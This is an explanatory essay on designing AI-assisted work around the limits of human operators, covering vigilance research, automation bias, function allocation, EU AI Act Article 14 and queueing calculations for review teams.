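# Designing AI systems around the limits of their human operators

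## Operators' limits and two ways of designing for them

Many automated systems, including a growing number that use artificial intelligence, depend on a person, whom engineers call the operator. The operator watches for faults, approves the system's actions, decides cases that the software cannot, or takes control when it fails. Operators include controllers in nuclear plants, radiologists who check an AI's reading of a scan, and programmers who approve a software agent's commands. Human factors engineering, the field that studies operators, began with radar sets, cockpits and chemical plants, and most of the evidence about what operators can do still comes from settings like these.

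A leftover design automates whatever engineers know how to automate and gives people the remaining tasks. For example, an airport might buy software that recognises most harmless bags in X-ray scans. The software clears the bags it can classify with confidence, and the screener gets all the others, at whatever rate the queue produces them and for as long as the rota requires. Management also expects the screener to notice if the software begins to clear bags it should have stopped. Nobody planned this job, which consists of what was left after the engineers had automated everything they could.

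Another airport buys the same software, but before deciding what it will do, the airport sets limits on how long a screener may view images without a break and how many images may arrive per minute. When crowding would push a lane past those limits, the airport slows the belt or opens a second lane. This is a protected-workload design, which limits what operators have to do and makes the rest of the system keep within those limits. Workload here means the demand of a task relative to what the person can give at the time, so the same stream of bags can be a light load in the morning and a heavy one at the end of a night shift.

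Airports already do some of this. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions rules that give baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and describes a field study that tested the limit. One group of screeners worked the usual 20 minutes, while the other chose when to stop, up to a maximum of 60. Both groups caught the same share of the simulated weapons and explosives that airports routinely add to the images. So a designer can be right to set a time limit but choose the wrong one.

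### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic case against leftover design. Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge considers designers who think operators are unreliable and want to get rid of them. But designers' own mistakes are a major source of operating trouble. Designers also never quite get rid of the operator, because someone has to do the tasks they could not think how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection that may not add up to a job a person can do, and designers have usually given little thought to supporting that job.

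In practice, the operator's job tends to come down to watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may now control the process like a beginner. Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of that time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

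Operators take over because something has gone wrong, so the process is in an unusual state and needs unusual actions. At that moment the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average, but a leftover design makes it likely that they will be less skilled and busier.

The operator also arrives without situation awareness, the human factors term for knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has little information to act on.

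Bainbridge thought that watching the automation was even harder. Citing wartime research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone then has to notice when the alarms break. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The plant is automated because the computer does the job better or faster than a person, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She ended by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

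This is an argument supported by small studies and some observation. At one plant, for example, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The points about fading skill and bad timing would hold even without any single experiment. The half-hour limit is weaker because it depends on individual experiments, and later evidence has complicated it.

Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* extends the argument to AI assistants with few changes. People who oversee an assistant instead of doing the work may fail to notice when they should step in, may not know the state of the work when they do, and may in time lose the skills they need to judge the output. The article recommends asking where software should monitor the person instead, as a spelling checker does. Bainbridge's point about checking probably applies more strongly to AI. An engineer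 could at least check afterwards whether an automatic plant controller in 1983 had followed its written rules, but no such rules exist for much of what people now delegate to AI.

### The operator as a subsystem

Bainbridge's designer treats human unreliability as a reason to remove the human. Another engineering approach is to write it into the specification. Oury and Ritter, in *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 book for engineers who build control rooms, take the user "off a pedestal" and count the person as one more subsystem. This protects operators in practice, though some critics object to calling people components. "Every component has safe operating conditions that give reliable results", they write, and they want engineers to apply the same standard to operators. By that standard, an operator pushed beyond safe conditions is no more to blame for failing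 than a pump run at twice its rated pressure.

Oury and Ritter use Jones and Endsley's 1996 analysis of aviation errors to show where operators fail. Jones and Endsley traced seven in ten system failures to operator error and sorted the errors by the stage of situation awareness at which they arose. In about 75% of cases, the operator had misperceived the necessary information or never perceived it. Failure to understand the information accounted for about 20%, and failure to predict what would happen next for less than 5%. Among the more specific causes, failure to attend to available information accounted for 35%, and a wrong mental model of the situation for 18%.

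If that is right, most failures happen before the operator exercises any judgement, so better judgement would not prevent them. The label "operator error" is still somewhat suspect. If a designer puts a reading on the fourth screen, where it is easy to miss, an investigator may well record that the operator failed to perceive it.

In 8.4% of cases in the same analysis, the operator had taken in the information and then forgotten it. This is a failure of working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. The share is modest, and good design can reduce it. Bainbridge advised that operators should never have to page between displays to collect the information for a single decision, because they have to remember something each time they change pages.

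The comparison with a pump is imperfect because a pump has its rating stamped on a plate, whereas operators, as Oury and Ritter acknowledge, vary more than other components do. Operators' ratings also depend on the task, and researchers know some of these ratings much better than others.

### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist N. H. Mackworth to investigate. The US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes his experiment, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.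 Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

What declines is less obvious than it seems. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates two reasons for missing something. One is poor sensitivity, meaning that the observer cannot tell a signal from the background. The other is a high threshold, meaning that the observer wants a lot of evidence before reporting anything. Let H be the share of real signals that the observer reports and F the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

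- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An observer who reports 90% of signals and 10% of non-signals has a sensitivity of about 2.56 and a threshold of zero. If the threshold rises to 0.75 and the sensitivity stays the same, the observer reports only 70% of signals and 2% of non-signals. Misses triple, from 10% to 30%, although the observer's eyesight and alertness have not changed.

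According to the National Academies, in many vigilance experiments sensitivity holds steady while the threshold for reporting a signal rises, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding conditions, where signals are faint, events come fast or the task loads working memory. The distinction matters to a designer because a rest break makes little sense for an operator who has correctly concluded that signals are rare.

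How far this applies to real work is disputed. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of occupational studies in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes among military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding staff. They infer from the effect sizes that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. This overstates its effect, because the statistic they quote, partial eta squared, leaves out much of the variation from other sources.

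Taylor-Phillips and colleagues read the literature differently. Among 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, they found only four from real working conditions, and those four disagree. Their own data cover 360 experts reading the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. The rate of cancer detection did not fall as the experts read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They got faster, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case.

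Control over the pace matters. A lifeguard or radar observer watches a scene that keeps changing, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, and these readers also chose their own breaks. Current evidence for the decrement is strong for passive watching at a pace someone else sets, but weak for a general half-hour limit on careful human work. The operator of an AI system falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the job is closer to watching a feed or working through a queue.

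### Looking for something rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with simulated baggage images. According to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

The participants there were not looking for real bombs. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a test closer to working conditions. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study,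 and missed 12% of the same cancers. The researchers admit that the two conditions differed in more than how rare cancer was, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. But one would expect people to try harder with what they take to be real patients, which makes the higher miss rate in the clinic more striking.

Researchers agree on the direction of the effect but dispute its size and cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their thresholds for reporting one by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Two findings suggest that the true shift is smaller. Shifts were bigger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, which few real jobs do. Smaller studies also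 reported more extreme results, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment in which 60 members of the public searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since a high threshold might come down if operators expected to find more targets, while a wandering mind needs a more absorbing task. Even the experiment's lower rate of 10% is far above the one in a hundred or one in a thousand that many operators face.

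An operator's chance of catching a fault may depend on how common that particular kind of fault is, rather than how common faults are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. An operator who finds plenty of ordinary errors in an AI's output could therefore miss most errors of a serious kind that occurs once in a thousand cases.

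### Relying on a machine that is usually right

When a reliable machine is monitoring for the same problems, operators check less themselves, which researchers call complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) reports experiments in which 40 people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. For some of them the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed.

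Automation bias, a related problem, is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. It leads people to overlook events the machine did not flag and to follow advice their own instruments contradict. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The volunteers who relied on their instruments alone responded far better than the aided ones to the events on which the aid failed.

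*Automation*, a report from the same research, adds that the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it made no error. Suppose the aid raises the chance of a correct response by 3 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 40 points when it is wrong (invented figures). It then helps overall if it is wrong in fewer than about 7% of events, since 3 ÷ (3 + 40) is 0.07. But the 40-point drop is not constant. If operators check less as the aid gets better, each remaining error does more harm while the number of errors falls, and overall performance may not improve as fast as the aid does. The remaining errors may also be the more serious ones.

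*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The review treats the two as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. Their existence is about as well established as anything in this field, but experiments in 1990s flight simulators cannot establish how large they are with a given AI system.

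### Too little work, and whether attention is fixed

Too much work clearly harms performance, and too little probably does too, though the evidence for the effect of too little is patchier and comes mostly from monitoring experiments. In one described by the National Academies, people monitored three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Making a dull task more mentally demanding has also kept performance steady, but only up to a fairly low level of demand. Beyond that level, performance dropped and again declined over time.

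Bainbridge reports a similar pattern for control tasks, citing work by Ephrath and Young. People did better by hand when they had one simple thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Evidently, help that is useful to a busy operator can worsen the performance of one with little to do. None of these experiments followed someone through months of shifts in which almost nothing happened, so they do not give a designer a minimum workload to aim for.

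An older disagreement about the nature of attention underlies the separate findings. Resource theories treat attention as a limited supply that work drains and rest restores, and some propose several supplies for different kinds of task. A more recent account holds that people's control over their attention slips with time, and that better mental strategies can make up for it. Sharpe and colleagues suspect that both views are too optimistic, and that biology sets a limit that training and motivation cannot raise. They point out that attention fluctuates rhythmically even in people who are trying hard, that experienced meditators still decline eventually, and that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline without eliminating it. They concede that the question is open, and that dividing limits into "hard" and "soft" may be too crude.

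Their evidence shows that limits exist and persist despite effort. It does not show that the limit is a fixed quantity, and the results from the million mammograms are hard to reconcile with a limit that is the same in every task. The airport's rota depends on which theory management accepts. If there is a fixed limit on how long people can watch attentively, management should rotate every screener on a timer, however experienced. If people can manage their own attention, management can let screeners decide when to stop, as the 60-minute group did without catching fewer of the simulated threats.

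## Deciding which tasks belong to a person

A rota makes sense only once someone has decided what the screener should do. Engineers call this decision function allocation. They list the tasks a system must perform and assign each one to a person, a machine or both.

In *Human factors in control*, the slides for a talk, Hollnagel (2023) sets out three principles that designers follow when dividing tasks between people and machines. One is the leftover principle. Under the compensatory principle, designers compare people with machines and give each task to whichever does it better. Under the complementarity principle, they allocate tasks so that people keep their skills and stay in control.

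### Fitts's list

The compensatory principle goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained a list of 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. Fitts and his co-authors thought that people surpassed the machines of the day at six things:

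- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

They thought that machines were better at five:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- repetitive routine work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- deductive reasoning, including calculation
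- doing many things at once

Taken literally, the list tells a designer to automate the five and leave the six to people.

Several of the human entries are now out of date. Fitts and his co-authors expected this, writing that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do. By 1962 Fitts was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Yet a 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite found that it was still the most widely used technique for function allocation.

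Updating the entries would not fix the problem with Fitts's rule. If designers give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, the person's share shrinks whenever the machine improves. With a capable enough AI, the rule becomes leftover design, in which the person gets only the tasks the machine still does badly.

The rule also compares people and machines one task at a time, although doing one task often teaches a person what they need to know for another. If an AI summarises loan applications more accurately than a loan officer, Fitts's rule assigns the summaries to the AI. But an officer who has not read the documents is unlikely to notice that the AI's recommendation relies on another applicant's payslip, and the bank may lose more from worse decisions than it gains from better summaries. The list also leaves out boredom, fatigue and motivation, and it doesn't address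 tasks that people and machines both do badly.

Fitts and his co-authors knew about many of these problems 32 years before Bainbridge. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some manual skill, and they wanted controllers to have active roles. De Winter and Dodou therefore defend the list as a scientific theory, meant to explain which tasks end up automated rather than to guide engineers. This is persuasive as history, since engineers did automate routine work first. It doesn't help a designer much, because knowing what companies usually automate does not settle what they should automate.

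### Designing the person's job first

In complementary allocation, designers first work out what job would keep a person competent and in control, then choose AI functions that fit around that job. The person may keep a task that the machine could do better, because the task gives them practice or information they need for other tasks. There is rarely one right allocation. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust'* cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, which concluded that function allocation is fundamentally about exploring the trade-offs between alternatives.

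*Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) turns the principle into a three-step method. The method comes from a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. A team of human factors specialists, AI experts and people who know the work carries out all three steps, and returns to an earlier step when a later one reveals a problem.

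**The first step is to analyse the present task.** The team watches and interviews experienced workers, because people often don't do a job the way the procedures describe. It then divides the task into subtasks and records, for each one, the objective, what the person does, what they have to know, how they learn it and who else is involved. This is a form of task analysis, a long-standing human factors technique for breaking work into goals and operations.

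**Step 2: design and score the human role.** For each subtask, the team lists AI functions that could support the person in one row and functions that would replace the person in another, so that it considers support as well as replacement. The team then describes what the person would do if the company adopted each function, and scores the resulting role. If the role scores badly, the team changes the AI functions and scores the role again.

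In step 3, once the role is acceptable, the team designs the interface by drawing a storyboard of how the person and the AI will work together on each subtask, down to the input fields and menus.

Zinsli and colleagues provide scales for two criteria, knowledge and learning. Knowledge is high if the person continuously applies the knowledge the subtask requires, medium if they apply it occasionally and irregularly, and low if they rarely apply it. Learning is high if the person gains direct experience, reflects on it and can test the resulting ideas in practice. It is medium if the experience produces ideas that the person can rarely test, and low if there is too little experience to learn from.

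### Scoring a reviewer's role

The example is a fictitious company that installs heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Its engineers spend too long preparing quotations, and it has too many old quotations for anyone to use. Preparing a quotation includes analysing the project data to produce a list of requirements, then planning a system that meets them.

The company considers having an AI do the whole analysis, in which case the engineer would tell it what to collect and review the requirements it produced. Zinsli and colleagues describe the engineer's role before and after this change but do not publish scores for it. The scores in the first two rows below come from applying their scales, and the third row is an additional option.

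| Who analyses the project data | What the engineer does | Knowledge | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer (today) | Gathers data on the building and past projects, looks for patterns and risks, writes the requirements | High | High |
| The AI | Instructs the AI and reviews its requirements | Medium, falling to low | Low |
| The engineer, with an AI search tool | Reads similar past projects that the AI has found, writes the requirements | High | High |

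Today the engineer has to interpret a building's data for every quotation, so knowledge scores high. Learning also scores high if colleagues and customers tell the engineer how earlier projects turned out. Without this feedback, learning would score medium, because the engineer would seldom find out whether an idea had worked.

Once the AI does the analysis, the engineer becomes a reviewer and uses knowledge of buildings mainly when a requirement looks wrong. The knowledge score is medium if that happens in every third quotation and low if it happens in one in a hundred. The score therefore falls as the AI improves, even though the job description stays the same. Learning is low from the start because the engineer sees conclusions and no longer works with the data.

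Automating the analysis also harms the planning, which depends on an understanding of the building that engineers used to acquire during the analysis. In the proposed design, the engineer thinks of possible systems, the AI lists points for and against each one, and the engineer chooses. This would score high on both criteria because the engineer keeps using and testing what they know, so a team that scored each subtask separately could miss the problem. Before automating a subtask, the team should check which other subtasks rely on what people learn from it.

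Zinsli and colleagues avoid the problem in their final storyboard by giving the analysis no AI support. This protects the engineer's role but leaves much of the company's original problem unsolved, because nobody has time to search the old quotations. The search tool in the third row might be a better compromise. Engineers would lose some practice at searching, which the company could probably accept, but they would still interpret the data themselves.

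The method is plausible, but Zinsli and colleagues are still evaluating it and offer no evidence yet that high-scoring roles lead to fewer errors. Two teams could easily disagree about what counts as "occasionally", and the method sets no passing score. Neither scale covers workload, so an engineer could score high on both and still have forty quotations due by Friday. The method allows additional criteria, so a team that wants a protected-workload design should add workload in step 2, while it is still easy to change what the AI does.

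### Can a better interface rescue a bad role?

Zinsli and colleagues leave the interface until last because they believe that even a good one cannot correct a role that people are psychologically unable to perform. They do not test this claim. The nearest thing to a test is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course.

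Besides teaching and marking, the tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each week, they read anonymised logs of at least five conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors skipped most of them.

The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it, but they disliked the job itself. In a workshop after six weeks, they called it boring, tedious and tiring. They could not tell whether their comments affected the assistant, and at that point they didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them change anything. The tutors also had no agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor later realised that they had seen something as a problem in one chat and judged it the opposite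 way in another.

In week nine the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' most common complaints, so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

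After about three weeks with these changes, seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them pick more interesting conversations. Several said that sharing had given them a sense of community. Seven of the eight also gave higher ratings for mastery, meaning how well they understood their goals and performance, and the other tutor's rating stayed the same. But when tutors rated how connected the work was to other people, seven of the eight gave the same rating as before or a lower one. All eight still worried about whether their comments made a difference.

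Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but that someone with authority has to set the standard. An interface also cannot make comments effective if nobody acts on them. The study therefore supports Zinsli's claim on the two problems that bothered the tutors most persistently. It counts somewhat against the claim on boredom, since the filter helped.

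The study also shows that role and interface are hard to separate. The filter gave tutors more say over which cases they reviewed, which is arguably part of the role. Rewriting the assistant's instructions was not an interface change, and it may explain some of the rise in mastery. There is no way to know whether it does, because all six changes were introduced together without a comparison group. The researchers also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so the tutors may have enjoyed the work more without doing it better.

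The claim seems right if it is limited to two things an interface cannot give operators: a standard for judging errors and the authority to have their corrections acted on. A team can check for both before designing the interface by asking who decides what counts as an error and what will happen when an operator reports one.

The tutors' experience also showed a problem with scoring roles on learning. Some liked the task because they learned from the assistant's answers, which would presumably raise the score. But Faas and colleagues warn that people who learn from a system may come to depend on it for the judgements they need to assess it. A scoring team should therefore give more credit for what operators learn from the cases, or from how decisions turn out, than for what they learn from the AI.

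### The objection that people are not components

Some researchers think design should not begin by dividing tasks between people and machines. Dekker and Woods (2002) make this case in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses a nickname for Fitts's list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that deciding who does what cannot work, because automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and automation work well together.

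Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticise what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a designer can replace a person with a machine and leave everything else as it was. This assumption generally holds only when the parts of a system do not interact, and in most workplaces they do.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a small simulation in which six tutors held online chats with six colleagues who played students. The colleagues opened a new session every minute until the tutor could not keep up. When tutors wrote all their own messages, sessions averaged 3.9 minutes and tutors could sustain 2.3 at once. When an AI model called LearnLM drafted the messages and tutors revised them, sessions averaged 5.1 minutes and tutors could sustain 3.5. The tutors' job had changed to reading and editing across more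 conversations. If the AI had only saved them typing, each session would be expected to get shorter. Dividing the number of simultaneous sessions by their average length gives a rough estimate of 41 sessions an hour per tutor with LearnLM and 35 without it, a much smaller gain than the increase from 2.3 to 3.5 would suggest.

Hollnagel and Dekker make a deeper criticism, which also applies to the idea of the operator as a subsystem. If designers think of people as machine parts, they will see human variability as a defect and try to remove it with training, procedures and automation. But designers never fully foresee working conditions, and systems function because people adjust. For example, when hospitals introduced new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, staff had to reconfigure the display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came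 to call the result the "normal" screen.

According to Hollnagel, a standard air traffic control clearance takes 4.7 seconds to say over the radio, and the abbreviated version that controllers actually use takes 3.0. Each arriving aircraft needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need about 700. If controllers followed the rules exactly and every transmission took as long as the standard clearance, the radio channel would be busy for 55 minutes of every hour, leaving almost no time for anything unexpected. At the abbreviated length, it would be busy for 35 minutes.

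These are good arguments against designing for an imaginary worker who always follows the procedure, but they are weaker against limits on workload. Laws limit lorry drivers' hours because drivers get tired, but they don't treat drivers as engines, since they leave them free to drive as the road requires. Hollnagel and Dekker describe good design as requiring "neither too much, nor too little" of people, and a designer cannot follow that advice without some idea of how much is too much. Limits can also protect the variability that Hollnagel and Dekker value, since a controller has room to improvise with 25 free minutes in an hour but not with five.

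Hollnagel's slides include another argument for limits, the "law of stretched systems", which he credits to Lawrence Hirschhorn. According to this law, organisations use every improvement to raise the pace of work until the system is at full capacity again. If AI drafts allow a tutor to manage 3.5 conversations at once, an employer may soon treat 3.5 as normal and look for ways to reach four. If the limit is in writing, the tutor can cite it when objecting to the increase.

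Critics of function allocation also have to explain what designers should do instead. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity do not explicitly answer whether to automate a given function. This is a fair criticism of Dekker and Woods, because even a team that only wants people and software to work well together has to decide what the software will do. Step 2 of Zinsli's method is a partial answer, since the team has to describe how the person's work would change instead of just crossing a task off the list.

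The objection is still partly right, because the role that a team describes in step 2 is imagined work, and any limit based on it is a forecast. Once the AI is running, the team has to find out what people actually do and be ready to reallocate tasks. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers, among other things, what is the stupidest thing they have to do to make the system work.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

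The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which can include systems that grade students. In the consolidated text, available as the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
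- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases per overseer, no minimum time per decision and no rule about breaks. An overseer with good training, a stop button and ten seconds per case might satisfy most of it on paper. A regulator could reasonably argue that such a person cannot oversee anything "effectively", or that the arrangement is not "commensurate with the risks", as the Article also requires. But a provider could dispute this, and the text has no figure that would settle it.

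The Article is mainly about how the provider builds and supplies the system, but workload depends largely on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. However, the Article lets providers meet their obligation partly by identifying measures for the deployer to implement, and a maximum caseload could be one of them. Such a limit would probably do more good than the requirement about automation bias, since a review of the research found that neither training nor instructions prevented that bias.

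Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the same amendment moved AI in machinery towards that industry's own rules to avoid overlapping requirements.

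The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules cover other existing systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A private company that starts using a high-risk system before that date, and keeps its design largely the same, may never have to comply with Article 14 for that system.

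## Calculating how much work an operator can take

Since the AI Act gives no figure for how much one overseer can handle, the designer has to calculate one. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the basic condition for any system in which people review what an AI produces:

V × L ≤ C

A review team's capacity is the number of cases it can handle in a given period at the required depth. It equals the available review time divided by the time a reviewer needs for one case at that depth. Four reviewers supply 240 minutes of review time an hour, so if each case takes three minutes, they can handle 80 cases an hour. If 120 cases arrive in an hour, the team would need 360 minutes. The reviewers then have to leave a third of the cases unreviewed or spend two minutes on each instead of three.

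L is easy to underestimate. Naito divides L into working out what kind of statement the AI has made, judging it, and responding, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate AI may shorten the judging, but someone still has to write the rejections. A designer who times only the judging will overestimate how much work the team can do.

Managers may also fail to notice when reviewers start to rush. Suppose 5% of cases contain an error, and a team catches 80% of errors when it reviews 60 cases an hour but only 60% when it reviews 120 (invented figures). At the slower pace, it catches 2.4 errors an hour and misses 0.6. At the faster pace, it catches 3.6 and misses 2.4. Missed errors have quadrupled, but a manager who sees only the caught errors will think the team has become more productive.

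### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence on how reviewers work when they have less time comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them to a higher pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better inventions to review.

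Examiners granted more patents as their hours fell. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. Examiners also seem to have searched less, since they contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted. They relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents.

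The extra patents were probably weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions approved by grade 14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be patented in both places than those approved by grade 7 examiners.

As well as changing how much time examiners have, promotion to the top two steps gives them the authority to sign off some or all of their decisions alone, and people whose work nobody checks may take less care. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. Within a grade, grant rates eventually fell gradually as examiners gained experience, then jumped at the next promotion. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may informally relax their checks at the lower grades too, so looser supervision could still explain some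 of the increase, though probably not all of it.

Most of the mistakes were applications wrongly granted, because an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it. An AI system has the same bias toward approval if a reviewer can approve an action with one click but has to explain a refusal. The study cannot show how much accuracy a reviewer loses when the time for a review drops from three minutes to two, because even the most hurried examiners had about ten hours.

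### Why reviewers need spare time

A team that receives an average of exactly 240 minutes of work per hour would satisfy the inequality but still fall further behind over time, because cases arrive unevenly. When few arrive, reviewers run out of work, and they cannot save the unused minutes for the next burst. Utilisation, the share of available working time that operators spend on cases, must therefore stay well below 100%.

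How far below depends partly on how long a case can wait. The standard queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, that handling times vary widely around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that whoever is free takes the next case. Then:

mean wait = P ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Here P is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a case arrives. It depends on n, the number of reviewers, and a, the average number of reviewers the incoming work would keep busy. Sixty cases an hour at 3 minutes each make 180 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep three reviewers busy, so a is 3.

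- A = (aⁿ ÷ n!) ÷ (1 − a ÷ n)
- B = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (n − 1)!
- P = A ÷ (A + B)

With four reviewers, A is 13.5, B is 13 and P is 0.51. The team could handle 20 more cases an hour than it gets, so the mean wait is 0.51 ÷ 20 hours, or about a minute and a half. The table gives results for the same team at other rates.

| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
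| 40 | 50% | 16 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 6 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 13 minutes |
| 78 | 97.5% | 28 minutes |
| 120 | Over 100% | Grows for as long as the overload lasts |

Going from 60 to 72 cases an hour is a 20% increase, but it almost quadruples the wait because it cuts spare capacity from 20 cases an hour to 8. A manager who sees reviewers idle a quarter of the time may be tempted to give them those extra 12 cases. If the extra cases can't be avoided, a fifth reviewer would bring the wait down to under a minute.

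If 120 cases arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 320 cases are waiting, and the team would need four more hours to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

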